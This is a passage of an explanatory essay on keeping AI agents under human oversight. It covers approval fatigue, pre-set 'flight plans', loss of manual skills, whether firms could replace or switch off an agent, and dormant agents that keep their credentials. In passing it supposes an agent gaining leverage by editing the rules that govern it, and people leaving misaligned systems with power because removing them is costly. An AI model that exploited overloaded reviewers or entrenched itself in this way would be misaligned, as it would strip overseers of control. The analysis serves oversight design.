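A person who can stop an agent reduces its leverage if they have time to judge what it is doing. Kulveit and colleagues think oversight may fail because AI systems will do too much work, too quickly, for people to follow. The Japanese trade article *「ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説」崩壊 AIエージェント時代に企業が迫られる“防御の再設計"* (ITmedia) reports a similar warning from NIST, the US standards agency, that people start to approve an agent's requests automatically if it asks too often. NIST recommends deciding in advance what an agent may do, in a "flight plan", and having software stop the agent when it departs from the plan.

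The invented firm could still review edits to settings by hand, because one edit can govern thousands of actions. If the agent proposed 20 edits a day and each took ten minutes to check, review would take a little over three hours. At 2,000 edits a day, it would take 333 hours, and reviewers would soon approve edits without properly checking them. The firm should therefore reserve human review for changes with large effects. AABB's *CISA Urges Stronger Endpoint Security Controls Following Cyberattack on Stryker* (2026) similarly reports that CISA recommends giving each account only the access it needs and requiring more than one administrator to approve high-impact actions. In the Kiro incident, the engineers did not need a second person's approval.

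An override also requires someone who can do the work once the agent has stopped. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) warns that AI could replace manual controls that people need in an emergency, as in a vehicle with no steering wheel or an industrial plant with no control console. Even where the controls remain, people may forget how to use them. Kulveit and colleagues add that this loss of skill can begin early, because companies and workers have less reason to invest in skills they expect AI to make unnecessary.

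However, companies can depend just as heavily on fixed rules. If each of the firm's 100,000 placements and scaling changes took a person one minute, the firm would need about 208 people working eight-hour shifts to replace its rules. Six or seven engineers could replace the agent if each of its 100 changes took an engineer half an hour. By this measure, the firm depends far more on its rules than on its agent, but the agent may have much greater leverage if it can edit those rules.

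Whether the firm can replace the agent also affects how willing it is to switch the agent off. If another model, an older rule or a few engineers could take over within an hour, a suspicious log entry would be enough reason to stop the agent. If stopping the agent would lose the firm a week's sales, managers might keep using it even though they no longer trusted it. Carlsmith considers an extreme version, in which people leave misaligned systems with some of their power because they would lose too much by removing them. A replacement may also bring little benefit if it shares the old model's faults.

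Outside pressure can make organizations accept more dependence on AI systems. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) proposes that armed conflict makes decision-makers more willing to give AI systems sensitive information and control over actions. Its case is strongest for fragile states in long conflicts, where AI could fill administrative and intelligence roles that people used to hold. The hypothesis is about governments at war, but a company short of staff during a major outage might make a similar choice.

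An agent can also have leverage when nobody depends on it. Help Net Security reports that about 76% of enabled agents in the Arrakis analysis had not run in the past 60 days but kept their credentials and connections. People outside the company could start about a quarter of these dormant agents through a web address that required no authentication. Some may have been waiting for a quarterly task. For the rest, a count of recent actions would show no leverage, and the owners could remove the agents' access without losing anything.
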